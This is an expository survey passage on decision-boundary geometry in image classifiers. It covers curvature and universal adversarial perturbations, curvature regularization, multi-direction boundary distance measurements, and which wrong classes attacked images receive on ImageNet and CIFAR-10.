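Universal perturbations fool a network on many more images than random noise does, so the boundaries near different images must have something in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first compared the boundaries' normals, taking the direction of each image's shortest perturbation as the normal. They collected these directions for many images on CaffeNet in a matrix and computed its singular values, which show how strongly the normals concentrate along a few common directions. The values fell much faster than those for random vectors, so most normals lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

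They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the top 100 directions. It fooled the network on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary random noise. Shared normals therefore explain part of the effect. However, the measured normals may be inaccurate, because the SuperDeepFool tests showed that DeepFool's perturbations can point well away from the true normal in larger networks.

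*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) compares two mathematical models of the decision boundary. In both, each image is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary.

The flat model treats the boundary near each image as a hyperplane and assumes that all the normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. The researchers proved that under these assumptions there is a vector v, no longer than √(em)/δ (where e ≈ 2.718), such that adding or subtracting v changes the label on at least a share 1 − δ of images. The reasoning is the same as for random noise, except that a random vector within the subspace has a typical component of 1/√m along each normal instead of 1/√d. The theorem allows both signs because some hyperplanes lie in the direction of v and others in the opposite direction.

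This works well for linear classifiers. The normals to their decision boundaries are differences between the classes' weight vectors, so with ten classes they span at most nine dimensions. In deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the limit on the length of v becomes too loose to explain why universal perturbations are so small.

The curved model adds the curvature of the boundary, which is positive where the boundary bends towards the image. An image that moves parallel to the tangent plane at its nearest boundary point would never cross a flat boundary. But if that point is at distance 1 and the boundary curls around the image in a circle of radius R, the image crosses after a distance of √(R² − (R − 1)²), or √(2R − 1). For R = 50, this is about 10, much less than the 55 that a random direction typically needs with a flat boundary on CIFAR-10. The image also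 crosses if it moves the opposite way, so the sign of v no longer matters.

For the theorem, the researchers assumed that there is an m-dimensional subspace in which the boundaries near almost all images have a curvature of at least κ in most directions. They proved that some vector no longer than

(1/κ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + 1/√κ

changes the label on at least a share 1 − δ − β of images, where β is the largest share of directions in the subspace that lack this curvature near any one image. The second term reflects the sideways movement in the circle example. The first is a safety margin for images where v happens to point slightly away from the nearest boundary. The normals can point in any direction.

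The proof also implies that random vectors from the curved subspace should work as universal perturbations, without an attack algorithm. To test this, the researchers measured curvature at boundary points near 100 CIFAR-10 training images on a small network, LeNet, and kept the directions with the highest average curvature. Random vectors from these directions fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images. Ordinary random noise has to be five times as long to fool it on most images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a similar fooling rate. Vectors from the subspace of normals did worse than those from the curved subspace.

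This is good evidence that shared curvature matters, at least in LeNet. Shared curvature also helps explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks, since the curved subspaces of LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), another CIFAR-10 network, had several directions nearly in common.

### Connected regions and mostly flat boundaries

*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) found evidence that each class in a network has a single connected decision region. People often picture these regions as split into many separate pieces, and *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, an online explainer about universal perturbations, assumes that they are.

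One experiment tested whether two images with the same label can be connected by a path along which the label never changes. The algorithm first tries a straight line. If the line leaves the region, it moves the line's midpoint back into the region with a small perturbation, then repeats the procedure on each half. The experiment used CaffeNet and covered 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. The first image was always an ordinary one. Depending on the setting, the second was another ordinary image with the same label, an image of something else that an attack had pushed into the class, or random noise pushed into the class the same way.

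The results suggest that a path always exists. The paths had ten intermediate points on average and were about 0.01% longer than a straight line. But the regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images from the same region stayed in it about 80% of the time, and mixtures of more images stayed in it much less often. The researchers checked the paths only at closely spaced points, so they could have missed very thin gaps.

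They also measured boundary curvature for LeNet and NiN near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With F as the difference between the two tied logits and H as its matrix of second derivatives, the curvature at a boundary point in a tangent direction v is

κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖)

Most curvatures were close to zero. The rest included both signs, but negative values dominated, so the boundary tends to bend away from the image. This is consistent with the curved model, which needs positive curvature in only a few shared directions. The imbalance can also help detect attacks, because a slightly perturbed image lies just across the boundary and, seen from there, the same surface bends the opposite way.

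The strongly curved directions were similar for different images. The researchers estimated 200 shared directions from 100 training images, then measured what fraction of the length of various vectors lies in the subspace spanned by those directions.

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

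The random-noise figure is about what chance would produce, since √(200/3,072) is 0.255. Adversarial perturbations lean strongly towards the curved directions, but about 59% of their squared length lies outside the subspace, since 0.64 squared is 0.41. LeNet was also much more sensitive to noise inside the subspace than to noise outside it.

### The directions that networks use to classify

The 2017 analysis recommended suppressing the shared curved directions to make classifiers robust. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) objected in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that networks also rely on these directions to classify ordinary images, so suppressing them would lower accuracy.

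To test this, they found the most curved and the flattest directions of the boundary around each class. They then kept only the part of each image that lay along a chosen set of directions and gave it to the network. A fairly small number of highly curved directions was often enough for the network to make nearly the same decisions as before. The flattest directions were much less useful. The sign of the curvature made little difference. Perturbations from DeepFool, FGSM and the universal algorithm had large components in the directions that mattered most for accuracy.

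The connection also held in reverse. When Jetley and colleagues restricted DeepFool to particular subspaces, it found short perturbations only in those useful for classification. In NiN, one direction looked like a faint pattern of diamond stripes. Adding it to almost any image, such as a picture of a deer, raised the score for "frog". This universal perturbation was a pattern that the network uses to identify frogs.

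This is compatible with the table above, in which the difference between two images hardly overlaps with the curved directions. A fraction of 0.10 means that about 1% of the squared difference lies in the subspace, but the network may base much of its decision on that 1%. An attack would then need to change only a small part of the image.

Jetley and colleagues also tested a defence that removes fine detail by shrinking images and enlarging them again. On AlexNet, shrinking ImageNet pictures from 227 to 200 pixels a side reduced DeepFool's fooling rate from 100% to 33% and the network's accuracy from 57.8% to 55.8%. But the defence did not make the network robust. Making the perturbations ten times as long raised the fooling rate back to 98%, and they were still only about 2% of the length of an average image.

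These experiments are a strong reason not to delete vulnerable directions from a network that already depends on them, but they don't show that every accurate classifier must use the same directions. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is far more robust than the standard one but only about one percentage point less accurate on unaltered images.

The experiments don't settle whether curvature causes the vulnerability or is just a sign of it, because the most curved directions are also the steepest. Jetley and colleagues got much the same results when they chose directions from DeepFool perturbations alone, which depend on the slopes of the logits and not on their second derivatives.

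### Curvature regularization

One way to find out is to reduce curvature during training and see whether the network becomes more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first examined the effects of adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on DeepFool images, after which its boundaries were farther from the images and visibly flatter, and the loss was much less curved. Before this training, the network's accuracy was 38.0% under the one-step attack FGSM but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. Afterwards, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, because extra steps help an attack little when the gradient hardly changes between them.

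The researchers then worked out why curvature of the loss might matter. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image, c the increase in loss needed to change the label, and ν the largest curvature of the loss, assumed to be positive. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the shortest perturbation has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = c = 1, this minimum is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.33 when ν is 12. The loss gets steeper as the image moves, so it reaches the threshold sooner.

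Their method, called CURE, adds a penalty to the training loss. It compares the gradient at an image with the gradient a short distance away and penalizes the squared difference:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

The direction z follows the sign of the gradient, a direction in which curvature tends to be high, and h sets the distance. A finite distance matters because many networks are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of their logits are zero almost everywhere. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy on unaltered images and under 20-step PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

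| Network and images | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the benefit of adversarial training without training on perturbed images. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the result. On the WideResNet, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%. However, these tests predate AutoAttack.

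Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature is a cause of robustness, not a by-product of adversarial training. CURE shows that penalizing curvature can make a network robust. But the penalty may also change how steep the loss is or how far it has to rise before the label changes, and both affect the boundary distance in their formula. A cleaner experiment would hold these two quantities fixed while changing the curvature.

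In principle, a flat boundary is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. A linear classifier has flat boundaries, but they can be arbitrarily close to the images. If a wrong class occupied only a tiny sphere far from an image, its boundary would be sharply curved, but small perturbations of the image wouldn't reach it. However, a boundary with strong positive curvature in every direction, which curls tightly around the image, must be close to it.

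Later work supports a role for curvature but does not fully isolate its effect. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) argues that low curvature is necessary for l2 robustness, because a gradient that is small at the image can grow quickly nearby if the curvature is high. It supports this with an upper bound on the effect of a perturbation, and the bound increases with both the gradient and the curvature. This shows that keeping both small is enough for robustness, but not that low curvature is necessary. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses limits on curvature to help certify a radius within which the label cannot change.

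Activation functions with low curvature can also help networks that already receive adversarial training. The robust accuracy of these networks on new images often falls as training continues, a problem called robust overfitting. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that such functions largely prevent it. Randomized smoothing, a defence that averages a network's decisions over many noisy copies of an image, also reduces boundary curvature, according to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. More recently, Paiton and colleagues found that vulnerability and boundary curvature are positively correlated, but the correlation doesn't show which one causes the other.

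The choice of flatness measure also matters, because multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the curvature of the loss but not the boundary. The formula for boundary curvature avoids this problem because H and ∇F scale by the same factor. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) describes a similar flaw in a measure based on a network's last layer. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all predictions unchanged but can make the measure arbitrarily large, so lowering it in training doesn't necessarily change the network's predictions.

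## Measuring boundaries along many directions at once

A minimum-norm attack finds one boundary point per image. The length of that single perturbation doesn't show whether the boundary is also close in many other directions. Paiton and colleagues therefore attacked each image 50 times, each time in a direction perpendicular to all the previous ones, and then measured where the boundary lies between those directions.

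### One perpendicular direction after another

The first attack looks for the shortest perturbation δ_1 that produces any wrong label. The next looks for the shortest one perpendicular to δ_1, the one after that for the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. For the m-th perturbation, the problem is

minimize 1/L(x + δ_m) + c · ‖δ_m‖

under three conditions:

- The highest wrong logit at x + δ_m exceeds the correct one.
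- Every pixel value of x + δ_m stays between 0 and 1.
- δ_m is perpendicular to every earlier perturbation.

L is the cross-entropy, so 1/L shrinks as the correct class loses probability. The constant c, found by binary search, sets how much the length counts. The condition on the logits rules out solutions that make all classes equally likely without making a wrong class the most likely.

The researchers used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. For each, they compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with one adversarially trained on perturbations of l2 length 0.5. They attacked 100 correctly classified test images, ten per class, and found 50 adversarial directions for each image. They then drew 100 random directions from the subspace spanned by those 50 and used binary search to find the boundary along each.

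The search is greedy. It fixes each direction before looking for the next, so a different early choice might make later perturbations shorter. Each attack can also miss the nearest boundary point, so all the distances are upper bounds.

### How distance grows with each direction

An appendix to the paper gives the accuracy of a standard network and an adversarially trained one after perturbations of fixed lengths. The table converts these accuracies into the number of images out of 100 that have a boundary within each l2 distance.

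| Distance | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number in the image by little more than one brightness step out of 256. In the standard network, this length is enough to reach the boundary in the tenth direction for 89 of the 100 images. The distance to the boundary keeps growing in later directions, but more and more slowly. The perturbations become noticeable at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the 50th for the standard one.

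A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine flat boundaries around an image. A perfect search would start with the normal to the nearest one, and no direction perpendicular to that normal would cross the same boundary. The same would hold for each remaining boundary, so the search would find at most nine directions. The 50 directions therefore suggest that the networks' boundaries curve around the image. Imprecise attacks may account for some of the 50, since a first direction slightly off the normal would let later ones cross the same boundary farther out.

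The boundary usually stays close between the 50 directions too. As the subspace gains dimensions, the average distance to the boundary in random directions and the spread of those distances both increase steadily. For one image, the average across the full 50-dimensional subspace was only 0.093. In a few cases, the boundary was much farther away between two of the directions than along either of them. The adversarially trained network had larger distances, but showed less of this variation relative to them.

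These averages leave out many directions because Paiton and colleagues counted a boundary point only if it was a valid image. In some subspaces, as few as 40% of the sampled directions had such a point for the standard network, and as few as 60% for the adversarially trained one. A direction that leads away from all the nearby boundaries is likely to leave the valid range before it reaches one. The reported averages therefore probably understate the distance to the boundary in a typical direction in the subspace.

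The MNIST results are also less favourable than the CIFAR-10 ones, although the researchers describe the two as largely consistent. In the standard MNIST network, about 98% of images had a boundary within 2 units in the first direction, 81% in the second, 15% in the fifth and 5% in the tenth. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. The researchers suggest that this is because most MNIST pixels are at or near the limits of the valid range, and a perturbation can't make a black pixel darker.

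Architecture mattered much less than training. Boundary distances were similar for the two standard CIFAR-10 networks, and somewhat larger for the adversarially trained WideResNet than for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. But both architectures are residual networks, the images are small, and each CIFAR-10 network was trained only once. Fifty directions are also only 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions, so most of the space around each image remains unexplored.

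### Isolated pockets and sharp protrusions

These measurements bear on an early explanation of adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely rare but close to almost every image, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin illustrated this analogy with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers but gets every rational number wrong. A randomly chosen real number is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier would pass any random test, even though errors lie arbitrarily close to every number. They asked why training would produce such a rule.

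The analogy can't be literally true of a neural network. Logits change continuously with the input, so if a wrong class has the single highest logit at some input, it also has the highest logit at every input close enough to it. A weaker version, in which the errors form many small separate pockets, is still possible in principle.

Paiton and colleagues argue that their results contradict this weaker version, as well as the idea that narrow protrusions of a wrong class reach towards the image. They attribute the protrusion idea to *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), by Tao Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues observe that natural images are close to the boundary of every other class, yet random noise rarely changes their labels. They conclude that the misclassified pockets around an image have low density, and use this to propose a way to detect attacks.

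The distance to the boundary stays steady across perpendicular directions, which is good evidence against a single thin spike, because turning slightly away from a spike's tip would make the boundary much more distant. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' two observations, because random noise rarely crosses even a perfectly flat boundary in high dimensions, as the previous section showed. A wrong class can therefore be close in 50 perpendicular directions and still be very hard to hit by chance.

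He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, tested how much room there is on the wrong side of the boundary. They designed an attack called OptMargin to defeat a defence that takes a majority vote over the network's labels for random points near the input. OptMargin searches for a short perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image, both on its own and when any of 19 fixed random vectors is added. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations had an average l2 length of about 0.25, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. The random vectors were about 1.7 long, seven times as long as the perturbation. Under the majority vote, with new random points, the network labelled only 5% of the OptMargin images correctly, compared with 71% of the Carlini–Wagner images.

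These numbers fit a flat boundary well. In 3,072 dimensions, a random vector of length 1.7 typically moves an image only about 0.03 perpendicular to the boundary. The largest movement among 19 vectors would be about 0.06, so an image that far past the boundary should stay misclassified when any of them is added. The measured difference between the two attacks is close to this, at 0.07. If the image were in a tiny isolated pocket, most of the random vectors would move it back out.

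Warren He and colleagues also measured boundary distances around ordinary and attacked images. They used 1,000 random perpendicular directions for CIFAR-10, and 784 directions and their opposites for MNIST. When a Carlini–Wagner attack had barely pushed an image across the boundary, moving it a short distance in most directions returned it to its original class. Ordinary images were farther from the boundary and usually had a greater mix of neighbouring classes. A small neural network trained on these distances and neighbouring classes could tell ordinary images from OptMargin images with about 90% accuracy, although an attacker who knew about the detector might be able to evade it.

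In random directions, adversarial training moved the boundary farther from CIFAR-10 images but closer to MNIST images. Paiton and colleagues found that it increased the distance on both datasets, but they measured in the directions where the boundary is closest. Adversarial training works against short perturbations, so there is no particular reason to expect it to move the boundary in random directions.

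However, the MNIST measurements by He and colleagues have a flaw. After adding a vector to an image, they clipped any pixel value outside the valid range, which changes the vector's direction. Paiton and colleagues repeated this procedure with 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of vectors remained perpendicular. The 784 directions therefore don't cover the space evenly.

### Principal curvature and the shape operator

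Distances show where the boundary is, but not how it bends at a given point. If a rod moves along the boundary while staying perpendicular to it, the rod's tilt shows how the boundary bends. On a flat boundary, the rod never tilts. On a sphere of radius R, it tilts by 1/R radians for each unit of distance, so smaller spheres have higher curvature. On an irregular surface, the rod may also tilt sideways relative to its direction of travel.

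The shape operator is a matrix that takes a small step along the boundary and gives the resulting change in the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For some steps, the normal tilts only along the line of the step. The directions of these steps are the principal directions, which are the matrix's eigenvectors, and the rates of tilting are the principal curvatures, which are its eigenvalues. For CIFAR-10, each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures. Their average is the mean curvature, which can be zero even where the boundary is strongly bent. At a saddle, for instance, the upward curve in one direction can cancel the downward curve in another.

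To see how the boundary bends within a subspace, Paiton and colleagues restricted the shape operator s to it by computing P s Pᵀ, where the rows of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. They measured curvature near 50 test images, at the boundary points in the first ten directions. Most networks use piecewise linear activations, which have no useful second derivatives, so the researchers trained versions with ELU, a smooth activation. The change hardly affected accuracy.

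Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. This is further evidence against protrusions, because at the tip of a spike pointing towards the image, the boundary would bend away from the image in every direction. Curvature was much stronger within the subspaces the attack found than within random ones. The boundary was also more curved near the images than at points that separate two ordinary test images.

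Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, more so near the images. The difference between the two kinds of training was smaller in random subspaces. A smaller test on the WideResNet, with ten images and eight directions, gave similar results.

Paiton and colleagues also claim that earlier work used incorrect curvature formulas. They tested the formulas on spheres of radius R, where every principal curvature is 1/R. The version in Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis, which doesn't scale the gradient to unit length, had large errors. The version Ben Poole and colleagues published in 2016 does scale it, and its errors are exactly those expected if it gave the right curvatures plus an extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface.

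The previous section's formula for boundary curvature gives the correct value of 1/R for directions along a sphere's surface. The sphere test therefore gives no reason to reject earlier findings that used this formula, as long as the researchers' code applied it only to directions along the boundary. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier calculations may have been correct for the cases they covered.

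### Negative on average, positive in a few directions

In standard networks, the mean curvature near images tends to be negative, so the boundary bends away from the image on average. Fawzi and colleagues had found the same imbalance in smaller networks. But the previous section's explanation of universal perturbations depends on positive curvature, which lets an image cross the boundary by moving sideways.

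The two findings are compatible because the mean covers thousands of directions and a universal perturbation needs only one. Suppose that 20 of the 3,071 principal curvatures are +1 and the rest are −0.01. The mean is then about −0.003, but the boundary still curves strongly around the image in 20 directions.

Measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fit this picture. On new images, the average curvature along LeNet's shared curved directions was strongly positive as long as they kept only a few of the directions. They also found strong positive curvature in cross-sections of the boundary along universal perturbations, even though the algorithm that computes these perturbations does not use curvature. Cross-sections in random directions were almost flat.

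Paiton and colleagues found negative mean curvature even within the subspace of each image's first ten attack directions, which is more surprising because the image is most vulnerable in those directions. But they chose directions separately for each image, by distance to the boundary, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose directions for their positive curvature across many images, so the two subspaces may have little in common.

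The choice of boundary points may also contribute to the imbalance. If a boundary point is the closest one to an image, at distance d, the boundary there can't curve around the image with a radius smaller than d, because another boundary point would then be closer. This limits positive curvature to 1/d but doesn't limit negative curvature. The published results don't show how often the limit matters.

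### The variety of nearby wrong classes

Each of the 50 perturbations ends in a wrong class. Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of these classes by their entropy, which is zero if all the perturbations end in the same class and highest if they are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. With natural logarithms, the maximum would be 2.20.

| Original class | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, adversarially trained |
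|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

On the ResNet-50, adversarial training increased the variety for eight of the ten classes and lowered it for birds and ships. The researchers conclude that similarity of meaning has less influence on which classes are neighbours in an adversarially trained network. On the WideResNet, however, the variety increased for only six classes, and it fell for cats, unlike on the ResNet-50. The average increase was 0.18 on the ResNet-50 and 0.07 on the WideResNet.

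With only ten images per class, changes in individual classes may be due to chance. The overall increase could simply be because the boundaries of an adversarially trained network are farther away, so the perturbations are longer and may reach classes that are out of range in the standard network. Comparing the networks at equal distances would help to settle this. The perturbations also seemed more meaningful after adversarial training. For example, when the adversarially trained network mistook boats for cars, the altered images contained shapes that looked like wheels.

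### Three meanings of "smooth"

Researchers who call a boundary "smooth" may mean that it has low curvature, that its distance from the image changes slowly with direction, or that its surface area is small. A boundary can be smooth in one sense but not in another.

A flat boundary has zero curvature, but its distance from the image, measured along a given direction, goes to infinity as that direction turns from the normal towards parallel with the boundary. A sphere centred on the image is equally far away in every direction but curved everywhere, and strongly curved if it is small. A stack of many flat sheets has no curvature but a very large total area.

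Paiton and colleagues write that boundary distances increase smoothly, meaning that the distance changes slowly. This could be compatible with the negative mean curvature they found. A boundary that stays close in many directions has to wrap around the image, but it could do so through several fairly flat pieces that meet at corners, like the faces of a box. The variety of wrong classes around each image makes this plausible, although the researchers didn't test it.

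Burfitt and colleagues measured surface area, which they call boundary volume because the surface has thousands of dimensions. They relied on a 1939 formula by the mathematician Hermann Weyl for the volume of the region within a distance ε of a surface. If ε is small, this volume is approximately

V ≈ 2ε · (surface area)

and curvature affects only the smaller terms that follow. The area can therefore be estimated by drawing random points and counting how many of them are within ε of the boundary. The researchers drew 100,000 points and ran FGSM on each, with ε between 0.0003 and 0.003. If the label changed, they counted the point as close.

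FGSM measures distance in the l-infinity norm, while Weyl's formula uses Euclidean distance. The researchers proved that the ratio of these distances is almost the same for nearly all randomly oriented flat boundaries in high dimensions, so switching norms should only multiply the area by a constant. This is less certain for trained networks, whose boundary normals tend to lie along a few common directions.

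They took these measurements both in small cubes around the training images and in small cubes around boundary points on straight lines between training images of different classes. They then varied dropout, a training method that randomly switches off part of a layer at each step to reduce overfitting. For each dropout rate from 0 to 0.5, they trained ten networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

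In convolutional networks, the boundary area around the training images was generally smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the area was smallest at a dropout rate of about 0.3, and accuracy was highest at 0.3 to 0.4. But the area between the classes generally increased with dropout, so the most accurate networks did not have less boundary everywhere. According to the paper's abstract, boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy, but this is true at most for the area around the training images.

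The results for fully connected networks were unstable. On MNIST, the area between classes fell as dropout increased in networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, but rose in those trained with the Adam optimizer. On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked at three dropout rates, each where the area between classes was at a low point, but the data were noisy. On Fashion-MNIST, the most accurate networks had close to the largest area between classes, so a smaller boundary does not always mean a better classifier.

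## Which wrong class an attacked image receives

The labels that untargeted attacks produce are evidence about which classes border each other. Paiton and colleagues found that attacks could push a single image into several different wrong classes. Counting the labels of many thousands of attacked images can show whether the wrong class is usually related to the right one.

### A count of 289,244 errors

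In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) measured where an attacked image's new label had ranked among the fooled network's predictions for the unaltered image. They used 19,025 ImageNet images that seven networks all classify correctly. Five of the networks are convolutional, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, and two are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The researchers perturbed each image using one network and tested the result on the other six. This gave 289,244 examples that also fooled at least one other network, 173,549 from PGD and 115,695 from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

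Before the attack, the new label was among the model's top three classes in 59.6% of cases and its top five in 71.1%. The correct class always ranked first, so the top five contained only four wrong classes. A label drawn at random from the 999 wrong classes would be one of those four 0.4% of the time.

The paper's text gives 215,717 top-five errors, which would be 74.6% of the total, but the supplement's tables give 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini–Wagner, which combine to 71.1%. A count of 205,717 would match the tables, so the text probably has one wrong digit.

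ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree of categories. Ozbulak and colleagues used this tree to count how often the wrong label was in the same group as the correct one. If the correct class belongs to a group of m classes, a wrong label picked at random would fall in that group with probability (m − 1)/999.

| Group | Classes | Stayed in group | Uniform chance | In top five |
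|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Primate | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% | 70.4% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Crustacean | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% | 80.1% |
| Musical instrument | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% | 74.1% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

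Dogs have the highest rate partly because there are so many dog classes. Their rate is 6.6 times chance, while the rate for crustaceans is 59 times chance. However, the ratio for dogs could not have exceeded 7.7, even if every attacked dog image had received another dog class, so neither the rate nor the ratio ranks the groups fairly.

Mechanisms are the exception. Only 45 of 2,814 errors stayed in the group, which is close to chance, yet 63.8% went to a class in the network's top five. The network's ranking predicted the errors about as well as it did for electronic equipment, but WordNet's grouping did not, probably because WordNet groups mechanisms by what they do, and objects with similar functions need not look alike.

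Uniform chance is an easy baseline to beat, because if attacks pushed most images into a few labels that happened to be animals, animal images would stay in their group by accident. As a rough check, the tables show that 90.0% of attacked images of organisms received the label of another organism. At most 10.7% of attacked images of man-made objects can have received an organism's label, since 89.3% stayed man-made. At this coarse level, the wrong label clearly depends on the original image.

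For the smaller groups, the same networks' errors on unaltered images would be a stricter baseline, but the selection of images excluded those errors. That baseline would differ between models. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) reports that vision transformers trained only on ImageNet make more severe errors on unaltered images than CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written class names.

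### How the examples were made

These attacks targeted a specific class on the first network, and were untargeted only in that a transfer to another network counted as a success whatever wrong label that network gave. A companion study, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021), describes the procedure. The researchers picked a random wrong class as the target and, if the attack failed, tried other targets, up to five in all. After every step they checked the labels given by the other six networks, and they saved the smallest perturbation that changed them.

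The random targets can't explain the 71.1%, because a random class is almost never in the top five. If anything, they should have drawn labels away from the top five. More likely, the perturbation weakens the evidence for the correct class in the second network, and a class that already scored almost as high becomes the top prediction.

The l-infinity limit for PGD was 38/255, nearly five times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Although a budget this large could carry an image far past the first boundary, the smallest successful perturbation was saved, so the recorded label was usually the first wrong one the second network gave. In this respect the count resembles the result of a minimum-norm attack. But the attack followed the gradients of a different network, so the class it reached first may not be the nearest.

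Counting only the examples that transfer also gives some images much more weight than others. An image could be counted up to 84 times, once for each combination of two attacks and 42 ordered pairs of networks. Dog images were counted about 21 times each on average, and all other images about 14 times. In the companion study, random noise or a contrast change within the same limit changed the label of about half the images for at least one network. PGD examples also transferred more often when the runner-up's probability was close to the top class's, with a correlation of 0.58. For such images the runner-up is the obvious candidate for the new label, so giving every image equal weight would probably lower the 71.1%. The class count also leaves out a third attack, a version of FGSM with momentum, which produced more transferring examples than the other two combined.

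The top-five share also varies between networks. For images of organisms, it was 86.8% for AlexNet and 55.6% for the smaller vision transformer, so the transformer's errors were harder to predict from its ranking. But the two networks put attacked dog images in another dog class about equally often, 81.7% of the time for AlexNet and 85.7% for the transformer.

### Hard class pairs

Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, ran 20 steps of untargeted PGD against a standard CIFAR-10 network. The network labelled almost half of the attacked dogs as cats and over 40% of the attacked cats as dogs. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each figure would be at most 11%.

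They called this part of their paper "Untargeted Adversaries are Targeted", and the gradient of the cross-entropy shows why. For an image of class y it equals

∇L = Σ p_j · ∇(f_j − f_y)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes j and weights each by its probability, as in the earlier three-class example. These weights can be very unequal, because probabilities grow exponentially with the logits. If one wrong class leads another by 2, it gets 7.4 times the weight. Once the attack has widened the lead to 4, it gets 55 times the weight. After a few steps, PGD may behave almost like a targeted attack on a single class.

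The formula that Hou and colleagues published leaves out the gradient of the correct logit. The coefficient of that gradient is as large as all the others combined, but restoring the missing term doesn't change the weights of the wrong classes.

The argument explains why attacks favour classes with high logits, but not why those classes should be related in meaning. Hou and colleagues define a "hard" class as one whose weight vector points in nearly the same direction as the image's last-layer representation, so saying that attacks favour hard classes nearly restates the formula. Empirically, cats and dogs, which people also consider similar, are hard classes for each other. One possible reason is that the network uses overlapping directions for different classes, which *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) investigates.

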